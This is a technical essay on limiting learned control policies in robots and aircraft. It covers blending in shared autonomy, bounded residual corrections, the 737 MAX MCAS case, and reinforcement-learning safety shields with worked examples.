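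*Learning Multimodal AI Algorithms for Amplifying Limited User Input into High-dimensional Control* (Rabiee, Ghafoori and colleagues, 2025) describes a test of ARAS, a system for people who can give only very simple commands. The person presses left or right, and the policy chooses among seven actions that also include moving forward, grasping and releasing. Twenty-three people without disabilities each did 90 trials of moving cups into bins, 30 in each of three modes. The success rate was 86.5 percent with manual control and 92.9 percent with ARAS, a difference that was not statistically significant (p = 0.086). People were significantly faster with ARAS, however, and needed fewer key presses. In the third mode, which was presented as fully autonomous, a hidden professional operated the robot and the success rate was 95.6 percent.

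Farhadi and colleagues found a larger gain in success than the ARAS study did, using a simpler task. Twelve people steered a cursor around obstacles, and blending raised their success rate from 72.1 to 98.3 percent and cut their average time from 8.4 to 3.3 seconds. A few participants still preferred no assistance.

Studies have repeatedly found that some people value control over performance. In *Shared Autonomy via Hindsight Optimization* (Javdani, Srinivasa and Bagnell, 2015), people were faster with a system that could help before it was sure of their goal than with one that predicted a goal and then blended its commands with theirs. Their ratings were mixed, though, because some cared more about control than speed. In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) let 17 people, including four with spinal cord injuries, adjust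 their own level of assistance. According to Zhou and colleagues, some of these participants chose to keep control even though it reduced their performance.

Zhou and colleagues found the same preference in a man with quadriplegia from a spinal cord injury. Shared control reduced his task times by about 16 percent without lowering his success rate, but he ranked unassisted control first both in simulation and on the real robot. He was a very experienced operator and had no training with the blended modes, so his ranking might change with practice.

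*SARI* (2022) cites surveys in which disabled adults who operate assistive robots preferred shared autonomy to both full control and full automation. People may want both help and a say in how much they get. Dragan and Srinivasa concluded from their user study that arbitration should depend on the user as well as on the robot's confidence.

### When two safe commands cause a collision

A person driving a powered wheelchair toward a pillar might steer 30° to the right to avoid it while the policy steers 30° to the left at the same speed. Either command alone would be safe. In an equal blend, the sideways parts cancel, and the wheelchair goes straight at the pillar at 87 percent of the commanded speed.

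*Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) points out that the average of two safe commands can be unsafe, and *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control* (2016) adds that it can be very hard to predict when this will happen. The average is sure to be safe only if every command between the two is safe. This is true of speeds below a limit, but not of directions that pass an obstacle on opposite sides.

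Giving the policy less weight when it disagrees with the person helps, but the two can still conflict. In the agreement-weighted blend of Zhou and colleagues, α is 1/(1 + exp(−6 × S)), which is 0.5 when the commands are perpendicular. They acknowledge that an object may hit an obstacle when the policy and the person try to steer it around opposite sides.

BlenDAgger's formula gives the person almost full control when the two commands are at right angles, but it still blends commands that differ less. If the obstacle is some distance away, the person might steer 20° to the right of it and the policy 20° to the left. Then S = 0.77, and with the earlier values for confidence and input strength, the target α is 0.58. If both commands have the same speed, the robot's hand moves within 4° of straight toward the obstacle. As the hand gets closer, the two headings should diverge and the person should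 gain control, if there is enough time.

A bad policy can also cause a collision without averaging, because in both systems it has full control whenever the person gives no input. So neither system passes the any-policy test for collisions. A cap on α would limit how far the policy could shift a command, but even a small shift can cause a collision when the person is steering close to an obstacle.

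Designers have three main ways to deal with this. The first is to commit to one option. ARAS acts on the most likely goal only if its probability is at least 80 percent, and otherwise it mainly follows the person's input or holds still. *Synthesis of Provably Correct Autonomy Protocols for Shared Control* (2019) notes that there may be no available command that blends "up" and "right", so its method chooses between them at random, with probabilities designed to meet a formal safety specification. Without such a specification, choosing is not enough, because a wheelchair that chose again between left and right ten times a second could zigzag into the pillar.

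Averaging goals can also work badly. In the method of Genua and colleagues, if two of the six items are equally likely and the other four are ruled out, the scaled entropy is 0.39. The remaining 61 percent of the weight goes to moving the hand toward the midpoint between the two items, where there may be nothing to pick up.

The second option is to add a safety filter or build its limits into the blend. Genua and colleagues require the hand to stay above a minimum height and at least a set distance from obstacles, and their controller looks for the best compromise among the movements that satisfy these limits. If the obstacle positions and the model of the robot's motion are accurate, the limits alone prevent the hand from hitting the obstacles, whatever the weights are, and would do the same for an unblended command.

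The third approach is to give the policy no control over some dimensions, as Stiffness Copilot does by leaving the hand's position to the operator. *Shared Autonomy for Proximal Teaching* (Srivastava, Iranmanesh and colleagues, 2025) used a separate weight for each control in a study of 50 people learning to race in a driving simulator. In one mode, an automatic driver supplied 80 percent of the steering and braking, while the student kept full control of the throttle. This prevented the automatic driver from accelerating the car, but it could still steer the car off the track.

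### Wrong goals and late corrections

When the software infers the wrong goal, the person has to notice and respond, and their command needs enough weight to change the course. Some designs make this last step difficult. In the method of Genua and colleagues, the weight of the person's command falls toward zero as the software's confidence in its estimate rises. If that confidence is high but the estimate is wrong, pushing harder toward the right item has little direct effect. The person first has to change the estimate through joystick movements and gaze, which the software tracks. By Bayes' rule, if the right item's probability has dropped to 1 in 1,000, new evidence has to favour it by about 1,000 to 1 to make it as likely as the alternatives combined.

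In their study, 20 people used this method to pick items out of a bin. The software took 2.6 seconds on average to become 90 percent confident of a target, and people took 4.4 seconds to retrieve an item. Retrieval took 11.2 and 24.7 seconds with two other blending methods, so early help saved a lot of time even though the software was below 90 percent confidence for much of the movement. The study did not test retrieval without assistance.

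Rabiee and colleagues simulated users who changed their minds, switching to a different cup a few seconds into the task and later to a different bin. ARAS still succeeded 97.8 percent of the time, compared with 69.4 percent for the method of Javdani and colleagues. However, the simulated users' commands were always consistent with their current goal, which makes their intentions easier to infer than those of a person who hesitates or presses the wrong key. Dragan and Srinivasa also identify the challenge of a feedback loop, in which people react to the help they receive and the software bases its next prediction on that reaction.

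Smith and colleagues measured how quickly a person can regain control in a simulated task. They timed the interval from the start of an intervention until the robot's motion was within 20 percent of the person's commanded direction and speed. The median was 0.15 seconds when the person took over completely, 0.20 seconds with BlenDAgger and 1.15 seconds with a fixed equal blend. A robot hand moving at 25 cm/s travels 5 cm in 0.20 seconds and 29 cm in 1.15 seconds. The equal blend is slow because the policy always keeps half the weight, so the robot can match the person's command only once the policy's command is close to it.

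These times start when the person intervenes, so they leave out the time it takes to notice a problem, which may be longer when the help is good. In the quadrotor study, Reddy and colleagues saw people turn the camera toward the target and then let the policy fly to the landing pad.

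## Limiting the size of a learned correction

Blending gives a policy a share of each command. Residual control limits how much the policy can change the command. A base controller chooses an action, the policy proposes a correction, and software limits the correction before adding it:

executed action = base action + clip(correction, −b, b)

The clip function leaves a correction between −b and b unchanged and moves any other correction to the nearer limit. If b is 0.1, a proposed correction of −5 becomes −0.1, so the executed action stays within 0.1 of the base controller's choice. How much safety this provides depends on the base controller and on whether small corrections add up over time.

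### Servos that a pilot can overpower

Aircraft engineers limited automatic corrections long before anyone used learned policies. *Piloted Simulator Investigation of Techniques to Achieve Attitude Command Response* (Key and Heffley, 2002) describes the series servo, a control motor in military helicopters that adds quick corrections to the pilot's input without moving the stick. Its corrections are limited to about 10 percent of the stick's travel in either direction, and it can reach that limit in about a tenth of a second. If it fails and runs to its limit, the pilot still has 90 percent of the control to counteract it. The patent *Combined series and parallel servo control for aircraft* also gives the pilot's ability to counteract a failure as the reason for a limit of about 10 percent.

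The trim servo moves the stick as well and has full authority, but it covers only about 10 percent of the stick's travel per second. A runaway trim servo would move the controls by about 30 percent of their travel in three seconds. The slow speed protects the pilot only if the pilot notices and responds in time, whereas the limit on the series servo holds even if the pilot does nothing.

The 10 percent limit restricts how much the system can help the pilot. At night, pilots benefit from a system that holds the helicopter at whatever angle the stick commands, because night-vision goggles hide the fine texture that reveals small movements. The series servo would need almost as much authority as the pilot to do this fully. Key and Heffley tried sharing the work between the two servos in a simulator, and modest use of the trim servo improved pilots' ratings, especially around hover. They also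 warn that when a series servo reaches its limit, the helicopter goes back to its unassisted behaviour, which the pilot may find unpredictable if it differs a lot from the assisted behaviour.

### Learning a correction to an existing controller

In *Residual Policy Learning* (2018), Silver, Allen and colleagues applied the idea of a correction to reinforcement learning. They kept a base controller fixed and trained a neural network to output a correction. The network's last layer started at zero, so at first the robot did exactly what the base controller chose. They did not restrict the correction to a small range.

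The method greatly improved some poor controllers in simulation. One hand-written controller pushed a block to a target almost perfectly, but its success rate fell to about 45 percent when the researchers cut the block's friction to about a fifth of its original value. Adding a learned correction raised the rate to nearly 100 percent. Noisy observations reduced the success rate of another controller, which dragged a block with a hook, to about 15 percent. The correction raised this to about 80 percent, while a policy trained on the same task from scratch never reached a meaningful success rate.

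*Policy Decorator* (Yuan, Mu and colleagues, 2025) added a bound that kept the correction in each action dimension between −α and α. The base controllers were neural networks trained on demonstrations and then kept fixed. During training, the method also applied the correction with a probability that rose from 0 to 1 as learning progressed.

These limits were mainly meant to make learning possible. The robot received a reward only when it completed the task, and one task required it to insert a peg with 3 mm of clearance. Large random corrections would make it fail almost every time, leaving it nothing to learn from. With both limits, the corrected policies reached near-perfect success on all the simulated tasks when they received exact positions instead of camera images. Corrections without either limit did not improve the base policies enough in the two tasks used to compare the components.

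Yuan and colleagues also varied the bound, α, in those two tasks. Final success rates varied little for values between 0.1 and 0.5 in chair pushing, and between 0.03 and 0.1 in cube stacking. They found that too small a bound can reduce final success and too large a bound can slow learning. Across all their experiments, they chose values from 0.03 for stacking cubes to 0.8 for turning a pen using camera images, so a designer can't reuse a bound from one task in another.

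A bound on each dimension can also allow a large overall change. The chair-pushing robot had 20 action dimensions and a bound of 0.2 on each, so the whole correction could reach a length of 0.2 × √20, or about 0.9. Coupling between the dimensions could make some combinations of changes much more harmful than others.

The base policy in this method is itself learned, so staying close to it does not guarantee safety. If the base policy chooses a dangerous action, a correction of zero leaves that action unchanged.

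### Correcting only when the base policy is unsure

Another way to limit a correction is to restrict when it applies. In *Accelerating Residual Reinforcement Learning with Uncertainty Estimation*, Dodeja, Schmeckpeper and colleagues (2025) used the base policy alone when its uncertainty was below a threshold and added the learned correction otherwise. They measured uncertainty either by the distance from the current state to the nearest state in the training data or by how much several base policies disagreed.

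The threshold started at a chosen value and decayed toward zero during training. By the end, the correction applied almost everywhere, so this gate guided exploration but did not limit the learned policy's control after training. A constant threshold would have limited it, but when the researchers tried one, the corrected policy could not perform much better than the base policy.

With the decaying threshold, the method matched or beat Policy Decorator in the main simulated tasks. However, it relies on the base policy being right when it is confident. In two versions of a kitchen task, the base policies had learned partly from undirected play, and their confidence was a poor indicator of whether they were correct. In those versions, the method did not improve on the base policy when it used the distance measure, but it did when it used the disagreement measure.

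Even a permanent gate would fail the any-policy test for most harms, because it does not limit the size of a correction once it opens. A bad correction can then push the robot further into unfamiliar states, where the gate stays open.

### Correcting a person's commands

The base action can also come from a person. In *Residual Policy Learning for Shared Autonomy* (Schaff and Walter, 2020), the policy is a copilot that adds a correction to a human pilot's command. The copilot learns to keep its average correction small while meeting a target for general goals, such as not crashing. It doesn't need to know where the pilot wants to go.

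Sixteen people tried the copilot in a version of Lunar Lander. They landed successfully about 90 percent of the time with it and significantly less often without it. Another 16 flew a simulated drone to a target. With the copilot, seven of them succeeded significantly more often and 11 crashed significantly less often. People commonly complained that the copilot overrode their commands in order to stabilise the drone, so they ran out of time.

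A penalty on large corrections discourages them but does not prevent them. In one drone test, a simulated pilot that was slow to change its commands flew with a copilot trained on the same kind of pilot. The crash rate fell from 23 percent to 1 percent, but the success rate also fell, from 68 percent to 6 percent. The copilot kept the drone stable by taking away most of the pilot's ability to reach the target. A hard bound would have preserved more of the pilot's control, though it might also have allowed more crashes.

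Sha, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient and Reliable Teleoperation through Real-to-Sim-to-Real Shared Autonomy*, tested a residual copilot on a real robot arm. It helped people mesh gears, thread a nut and insert a peg, all with less than 1 mm of clearance. The software multiplied the copilot's output by a fixed scale before adding it to the operator's target for the hand's position, rotation and grip. It also limited how far the joint targets could move in each step, whether or not the copilot was in use. This limit restricts the arm's speed but not where it ends up.

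Twelve novices did the gear and peg tasks, and four experienced operators threaded the nut. The copilot raised success rates in all three tasks and generally reduced completion times. In the peg task, it held the hand just above the object while the operator decided when to grasp.

The copilot helped less when the pilot's commands were already good. In simulation, Sha and colleagues measured progress on each task from 0 to 1. With a simulated pilot built from a few minutes of human data, the copilot raised average progress in threading the nut from 0.16 to 0.81. With a near-optimal simulated pilot, it raised progress on the nut only from 0.61 to 0.74 and reduced progress on the peg from 0.99 to 0.93.

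### How small corrections add up

A bound on each correction does not by itself bound their combined effect. Let x be the distance from a desired state, let x' be its value one step later, and let u be a correction between −0.1 and 0.1. Suppose the base controller removes a fifth of any error at each step:

x' = 0.8x + u

If x is at most 0.5, the next value is at most 0.8 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.5. The same holds for negative values, so if x starts at 0, it stays between −0.5 and 0.5 whatever the policy does. The limit is also the sum of repeated maximum corrections, with the earlier ones shrunk by the base controller: 0.1 × (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + …) = 0.1/(1 − 0.8) = 0.5.

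Now suppose nothing removes the error:

x' = x + u

Without damping, a correction of 0.1 at every step moves x to 10 after 100 steps and 100 after 1,000, so limiting the size of each correction does not limit x. Weak damping does limit x, but the bound may be too loose to be useful. If the base controller removes only 2 percent of the error per step, x can approach 0.1/0.02 = 5. If errors instead grow by 5 percent per step, the same corrections can push x to about 261 in 100 steps.

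Which equation applies can depend on what the action means. In the study by Sha and colleagues, operators commanded a target position and the copilot shifted it. If software capped the shift at 1 cm, the target would stay within 1 cm of the operator's choice however long the task lasted. In the cube-stacking task of Yuan and colleagues, each action was a change in the hand's position. Corrections of 1 mm per step could therefore move the hand 10 cm in 100 steps unless the base policy counteracted the drift. The base policy was a neural network, so it was not guaranteed to damp the drift.

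If a system has no damping, designers need a separate limit on the total correction. Software can add up the corrections it has executed and refuse any that would take the sum outside, say, −0.5 to 0.5. In the undamped example, x equals this sum, so it stays within the same limits. An agent that makes payments needs a similar limit, because a cap on each payment does not limit how much it spends in a day.

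*Enforcing Hard State-Dependent Action Bounds on Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* (De Cooman, Suykens and Ortseifen) describes how to train a policy under limits that change with the situation. The policy outputs a number between −1 and 1, and software rescales it to the current limits. For example, if each correction is limited to 0.1 in either direction and their sum to 0.5, then once the sum reaches 0.45, the next correction must be between −0.1 and 0.05. Linear rescaling would turn an output of 0 into a correction of −0.025, so the paper also offers versions that keep a chosen point fixed, such as having an output of 0 always produce no correction. When the total is limited, the policy should also receive the current sum as an input, because the sum affects which correction a given output produces.

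The damping argument also requires the base controller to keep its full strength. In *Safe residual reinforcement learning for helicopter aerial refueling*, Jayarathne, Paternain and Mishra trained a policy to correct a helicopter's commands as it approached a fuel hose behind a tanker aircraft. In simulation, the average docking error was 0.25 m, 24 percent lower than with the base controller alone. They state that limiting the corrections guarantees stability, because the base controller is stable on its own. But their software also weights the base controller's command and the policy's correction, and the policy's weight can rise from 0.1 to 0.9 as the helicopter nears the hose.

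In the example above, suppose x would keep its value if left alone, and the base controller's command of −0.2x produces the factor of 0.8. If the base controller's weight drops to 0.1, it removes only 2 percent of the error per step, while the correction, at a weight of 0.9, can add up to 0.09. The limit on x is then 0.09/0.02 = 4.5, nine times the earlier limit. The refuelling helicopter may well be stable, because it has a separate inner controller that keeps working at full strength, but the stability of the base controller alone does not prove it.

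### The Boeing 737 MAX

The failure of the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) on the Boeing 737 MAX 8 shows how a limit on an automatic correction can stop protecting people. MCAS was fixed software, not a learned policy. It could push the aircraft's nose down by tilting the horizontal tail, called the stabilizer. On 29 October 2018, Lion Air Flight 610, a 737 MAX 8, crashed into the Java Sea about 13 minutes after take-off. All 189 people on board died, according to *Accredited representative to NTSC investigation of collision with terrain*, a notice from the ATSB, Australia's air-safety investigator.

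Boeing raised this limit during development. MCAS could originally move the stabilizer by 0.6 degrees, according to the Anchorage Daily News article *Indonesia's devastating final report blames Boeing 737 MAX design, certification* (2019), which cites the Indonesian investigators' final report. Under the later design, it could move the stabilizer by up to 2.5 degrees at low speeds, about four times as far.

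Boeing's safety analysis did not fully cover the larger movement. AirlineRatings' *Lion Air MAX report finds Boeing, airline, pilots contributed to tragedy* reports that Boeing classified an unwanted activation as "major" rather than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". Under that classification, Boeing did not test the full 2.5 degrees in a flight simulator or examine repeated false activations. Following guidance from the US regulator, it also assumed that pilots would respond within three seconds, but the Lion Air pilots took longer.

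Repeated activations made the limit much weaker. A stabilizer stays where the last command left it, so its position behaves like x' = x + u, where x is the current position and u is the commanded change. Two activations of 2.5 degrees would move it by 5 degrees if its range allowed and the pilots did not move it back between activations. Only the pilots countered this accumulation, and they had to do so while working out what was wrong.

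Bad data caused the activations. The Los Angeles Times' *Boeing Max design and pilot failures blamed for Lion Air crash* (2019) reports that investigators told victims' families MCAS relied too heavily on a single sensor. This sensor measured the angle between the wing and the oncoming air (the angle of attack). The final report concluded that MCAS should have had a fail-safe design and a redundant system.

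Boeing responded with three software changes. MCAS now turns on only if both angle-of-attack sensors agree, and it activates only once in response to a false reading. Its total movement is also limited so that pilots can always overcome it with the control column. This limit gives pilots the same kind of protection as the 10 percent limit on a helicopter's series servo.

MCAS was not the only cause of the crash. The final report lists nine contributing factors (Molloy, 2019, *Lion Air Flight 610*), and the investigators also blamed the airline's maintenance, the pilots and a supplier.

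The case isn't evidence of how learned policies behave, but its lessons about limits apply to any correction, learned or not. A wrong correction caused by a false sensor reading is just as harmful whether the logic that produced it is fixed or learned. When engineers raise a bound, they need to redo the safety analysis that justified the old one, assuming the largest correction is repeated as often as the design allows. If that analysis assumes a person will undo the corrections, they also need to test how long people take to recognise the problem.

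### When the base controller is badly wrong

A tight bound also limits how much a good policy can help. Suppose a fault in the base controller adds 0.3 to the error at every step:

x' = 0.8x + 0.3 + u

Without a correction, x settles at 0.3/0.2 = 1.5. The table shows where x settles if the policy always applies the largest correction in the right or wrong direction.

| Bound on u | Right direction | Wrong direction |
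|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 0.1 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 3.0 |

With a bound of 0.1, even a perfect policy leaves two thirds of the error. A bound of 0.3 lets a perfect policy remove the whole error, but also lets a bad policy double it.

In the noisy hook task, the controller that Silver and colleagues started with failed 85 percent of the time, and small adjustments may not be enough to fix a controller that poor. Yuan and colleagues assume a base policy that already makes reasonable progress, and they consider a very poor one not worth improving. If the bound is tight, it may be better to repair or replace a poor base controller than to learn a correction for it.

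If engineers know which way the base controller errs, they can allow corrections in that direction only. With u between −0.3 and 0, a good policy can still bring x to 0, and the worst a bad one can do is leave x at 1.5. This limit relies on the fault staying the same. If someone repairs the base controller and removes the extra 0.3, a bad policy can use the same range to drive x to −1.5.

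## Shields that block unsafe actions

Bounds on residual corrections are usually the same in every state, but a shield's limits can vary between states because it computes them from a specification of the harm and a model of how the system behaves. In each state, the shield allows only actions after which safety can still be maintained, and the learned policy chooses among them. A shield can pass the any-policy test for the harm in its specification, as long as its model is right.

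### Computing the safe actions

Because reinforcement learning works by trial and error, an agent may cause harm while it learns. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues prevent this with a shield that is active during and after training.

In one example, a policy learns when to open the valve that fills a hot-water tank so as to save energy, and a shield keeps the tank from overflowing or running dry. The tank holds 100 litres. The open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres a second, and 0 to 1 litre a second flows out. Frequent switching wears out the valve, so each setting must last at least three seconds. The heater's energy use depends on the water level, but nobody has worked out how.

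Engineers and software build the shield in five steps:

1. Engineers write a safety specification in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what happens over time. For the tank, the level must always stay above 0 and below 100, and a valve that has just opened or closed must keep its setting for two more seconds. Any violation must show up after a finite time. "The tank never overflows" meets this condition, but "the tank eventually fills up" does not.
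2. They write an abstraction, a coarse model of the environment. It must include everything the real system could do, and it may include more. The tank's abstraction contains the possible flows but no probabilities, and it leaves out the heater.
3. Software combines the specification and the abstraction into a game. In each turn, the environment picks any event that the abstraction permits, and the system picks an action. The tank's game has 602 states, which keep track of the water level and of how recently the valve moved.
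4. Software computes the winning region, the set of states from which the system can avoid a violation forever, whatever the environment does.
5. In each state, the shield allows only the actions that keep the game in the winning region.

In the fourth step, software works backwards from the violations. Suppose the tank holds 1 litre and the valve has to stay closed for one more second. The last litre may flow out in that second, so this state is not in the winning region. A state with 2 litres and two seconds to wait can lead to it, so the software removes that state too, and then the state with 3 litres and three seconds to wait. It stops there because with 4 litres and three seconds to wait, at least 1 litre remains when the valve can open again, and an open valve lets in at least as much as flows out. The shield therefore blocks closing the valve when the tank holds less than 4 litres.

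The upper limit is worked out in the same way. An open valve can add 6 litres in three seconds, at 2 litres a second with nothing flowing out. Opening the valve at 93 litres can therefore raise the level to 99, but opening it at 94 could raise it to 100, so the shield blocks opening above 93. The table gives the full rules for levels in whole litres, which apply once the current setting has lasted three seconds.

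| Valve | The policy may leave it as it is | The policy may switch it |
|---|---|---|
| Open | At 97 litres or below | At 4 litres or above |
| Closed | At 2 litres or above | At 93 litres or below |

Between 4 and 93 litres, the policy can choose either setting. If the valve is open at 98 litres, the policy can only close it.

### Offering a list or replacing a choice

A shield can act before or after the policy chooses. A preemptive shield gives the policy a list of safe actions to choose from. A post-posed shield lets the policy propose any action and replaces it if it is unsafe. At 95 litres with the valve closed, a preemptive shield offers only "stay closed". A post-posed shield keeps the valve closed if the policy proposes "open".

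Preemptive and post-posed shields use the same winning region, so they give the same guarantee. A preemptive shield needs a policy that can choose from a changing list of actions, while a post-posed shield works with a finished policy that has no information about the shield.

The designer of a post-posed shield also has to decide which safe action it substitutes for an unsafe one. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* lists several options, including a fixed action such as braking, the least risky action, or the safe action to which the policy assigns the highest value. Alshiekh and colleagues also let the policy output a ranked list of actions, and the shield executes the first safe one. The choice of substitute affects how well the system performs and what the policy learns, but not the safety guarantee.

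### What the shield guarantees

Alshiekh and colleagues prove two theorems. The first, correctness, states that the system never violates the specification and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. The proof follows the game step by step. The system starts in the winning region, and every allowed action keeps it there, whatever the environment does next. Because the region contains no violations, the system never violates the specification. By definition, every state in the region has at least one action that keeps the system there, so the shield always has an action to allow.

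The proof makes no assumption about how the policy chooses actions, so the shield's guarantee against the specified harms holds for any policy. The proof does require the system to start in the winning region. For example, no shield can guarantee safety if the tank starts with 1 litre and the valve has just closed.

The second theorem, minimal interference, states that the shield blocks an action only if it has to. Suppose it blocks an action because the next state would be outside the winning region. From there, the environment can force a violation through a finite sequence of events that the abstraction permits. An environment that picks at random among the permitted events has some chance of producing such a sequence, whatever the policy does later. This environment fits the abstraction and everything observed so far, so a shield that allowed the action could not guarantee safety.

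A shield is "minimal" only relative to the abstraction it is built from. If engineers didn't know the valve's flow and allowed for up to 5 litres a second, the shield would have to forbid opening the valve when the level was above 84 litres, even if the real flow never exceeded 2 litres a second.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested shields in four simulated settings. In one, a car learned to drive around a block. Its policy received the car's exact position and heading, but the shield's only input about the car's surroundings was which sides were within 60 pixels of a wall. Software computed this shield in two seconds. The shielded car never crashed, while a car without a shield was still crashing at the end of training. In the video game Seaquest, the policy received only the screen image, and the shield made sure that the submarine surfaced before its oxygen ran out. The shield's inputs came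 directly from the game simulator, so this test did not show how well a shield works with faulty measurements.

### Wrong models, hidden states and missing harms

The guarantee no longer holds if the real system does something that the abstraction rules out. If a pressure surge pushes 3 litres a second through the valve, opening it at 93 litres can add 9 litres and flood the room, even though the policy follows every rule and the shield works as designed.

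A shield can stop blocking actions when it detects that the environment has departed from its abstract model. Alshiekh and colleagues require the shield to work only in environments that fit the model, so they count any departure as a permanent win for the system. Every action after that also counts as winning, so the shield allows them all. An engineer who uses this construction needs a separate alarm or fallback for when observations contradict the model.

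A shield also needs the current state as input. When the state is only partly observable, the shield can track the set of states the system might be in. *Compositional shield synthesis for safe reinforcement learning in partial observability* (2025) computes safe actions for each of these sets and uses smaller sub-shields to limit how large the sets become. If the tank's gauge can be wrong by up to 3 litres, a reading of 92 means the tank could hold anywhere from 89 to 95 litres. The shield has to forbid opening the valve at any reading above 90 and closing it at any reading below 7. This margin protects the tank only if the error stays within 3 litres, so it would fail if the gauge were stuck at 50.

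A shield doesn't prevent harms that the specification leaves out. A policy that saves energy by keeping the tank at 5 litres satisfies every rule above but leaves too little water for a bath. In Seaquest, the specification covered only when the submarine must or must not surface, so enemies could still destroy it. Minimal interference makes such omissions matter more, because the shield allows every action that the specification doesn't rule out.

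### The cost of looking ahead

When a shield has to track several things together, their numbers of states multiply. Two tanks that share a water supply could need 602 × 602 states, or about 360,000, and three could need more than 200 million. Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) note in *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* that the computation needed to build a complete shield in advance grows exponentially with the number of state and action dimensions. Engineers can leave out anything they are sure doesn't affect safety, as with the water heater.

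Könighofer and colleagues avoid the full computation by analysing only the states that the agent could reach soon. While a service robot drives down a corridor, for example, the shield can compute which turns will be safe at the end, allowing for every way that other robots might move in the meantime. The analysis has no guaranteed finishing time, so the robot must be able to wait safely if it reaches the end of the corridor first. The analysis also covers only a fixed number of steps ahead, so the robot may end up in a state where every option is dangerous.

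A mathematical proof can sometimes replace the list of states. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, use the example of a train that must stop before a point e on the track. Let x be its position, v its speed, A its acceleration, B its braking rate and T the longest time between decisions. The shield allows the train to accelerate only if

x + vT + AT²/2 + (v + AT)²/(2B) ≤ e

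The first three terms give the train's position after it has accelerated for T seconds, and the last term is the distance it then needs to stop. At 20 m/s, with A = 0.5 m/s², B = 1 m/s² and T = 1 second, the train travels 20.25 m while accelerating and needs another 210 m to stop. The shield blocks acceleration when less than about 231 m remains. An expert proves once that this rule is safe for every position and speed, and the shield then only has to evaluate the formula.

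Writing the model takes work in all of these approaches. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* calls this the main remaining obstacle now that software can connect shields to standard learning tools. Its tool handles only small state spaces and generates models automatically only for simple grid worlds, so users must write their own for anything else.

### Allowing a small risk at each step

A strict shield blocks any action that could lead to a violation, however unlikely. *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) describes a version of the tank in which an open valve is equally likely to let in 1 or 2 litres each second, and the outflow is equally likely to be 0 or 1. If the valve opens at 94 litres, the tank overflows only if the inflow is 2 and the outflow 0 for three seconds in a row. The chance of that is (1/4)³, or 1 in 64, but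 a strict shield still blocks opening the valve. On a slippery surface, where nearly every movement carries some risk, it may block almost every action.

Probabilistic shields allow some risk. *Easy-to-Use Shielding* defines the risk of an action as the probability of an eventual violation if the agent takes that action and then behaves as safely as possible. The shield allows actions whose risk is at or below a threshold, or the least risky action if none meets it. In the simulated grid with lava, where the agent slipped with a probability of 0.1, shields with thresholds of 0.01 and 0.001 prevented most but not all falls.

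Limiting the risk of each action does not limit the total risk over many actions. If an agent takes a risk of 0.001 at each of 1,000 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure is 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63 percent. The shield does not account for this accumulation because, at every step, it calculates the risk of the current action as if the agent will behave safely afterwards. With a threshold of 2 percent, the tank's shield would allow the valve to open at 94 litres every time. A policy that opened the valve at that level 100 times would have a 79 percent chance of causing an overflow.

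So a per-action shield can guarantee that no single action has more than a 2 percent risk, whatever the learned policy does, and still not guarantee that the tank is unlikely to overflow this year, which is usually what people care about.

### Limiting the total risk

A strict shield keeps every policy safe and doesn't interfere with policies that are already safe. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit on total risk above 0 and below 1, there are environments where no shield can do both.

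The proof uses an environment with five states, in which a coin toss sends an agent to one of two rooms. Each room has a safe action and a reckless action that always causes failure, and the total probability of failure must not exceed 50 percent. A policy that is reckless only in the first room, or only in the second, fails half the time and so meets the limit. A policy that is reckless in both rooms always fails.

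If the shield allows the reckless action in both rooms, the third policy breaks the limit. If it blocks the action in either room, it interferes with an acceptable policy. The right decision depends on what the policy would have done in the other room, but the shield only observes the room that the agent is in.

Heck and colleagues analyse several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the policy would have acted as safely as possible everywhere else. It never interferes with an acceptable policy, but in the two rooms it would allow both reckless actions. A pessimistic shield assumes the worst about everything not yet observed. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but it was overly conservative in their experiments.

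A saturated shield is a better compromise. It keeps the total risk within the limit, but allowing any further policy would let the risk exceed it. In the two rooms, one saturated shield allows recklessness only in the first room and another only in the second, so someone has to choose between them. To approximate a saturated shield, software starts with a strict shield and goes through a record of the policy's proposals. It adds each proposal to the permitted set if the worst policy that the enlarged shield allows would still meet the limit.

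The software can also do this while the agent operates, but it must wait until an episode ends to update the shield. If it updated the shield immediately, it would permit the reckless action in whichever room the coin flip sent the agent to, so the agent would always fail.

The experiments covered a slippery corridor, two drone-delivery tasks and a device that must serve requests before its battery runs out. The table shows results for policies that ignored safety. Each cell gives the total probability of failure and the share of the policy's actions that the shield allowed.

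| Shield | Battery task, limit 5% | Smaller drone task, limit 20% |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.9%, all | 24.0%, all |
| Strict | 0%, 77% | 0%, 21% |
| Limit on the risk each action adds | 47.9%, about 100% | 24.0%, about 100% |
| Total limit, updated between episodes | 4.7%, 84% | 16.0%, 54% |
| Total limit, built from a record | 5.0%, 85% | 20.0%, 66% |

In these two cases, the per-action shield let through almost every action, and the policy failed as often as without a shield. The shields with a total limit stayed within it and blocked fewer actions than the strict shield. Even the slowest of them handled about 700 decisions a second, which is fast enough for many uses. All of them relied on exact knowledge of the environment's probabilities, which is rarely available outside a simulation.

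### Building a shield from data

When the probabilities are unknown, software can estimate them from data, but the estimates may understate the risk. If an action never fails in 100 trials, the simplest estimate of its failure rate is zero, but a standard 95 percent confidence interval still extends to 3.6 percent. After 1,000 trials without a failure, the interval extends to 0.37 percent.

The shield in *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) assumes that every unknown probability takes the worst value in its interval. If the intervals contain the true probabilities, the total risk stays within the limit for every policy. Software makes the intervals wide enough to contain the true probabilities with a chosen confidence, such as 95 percent.

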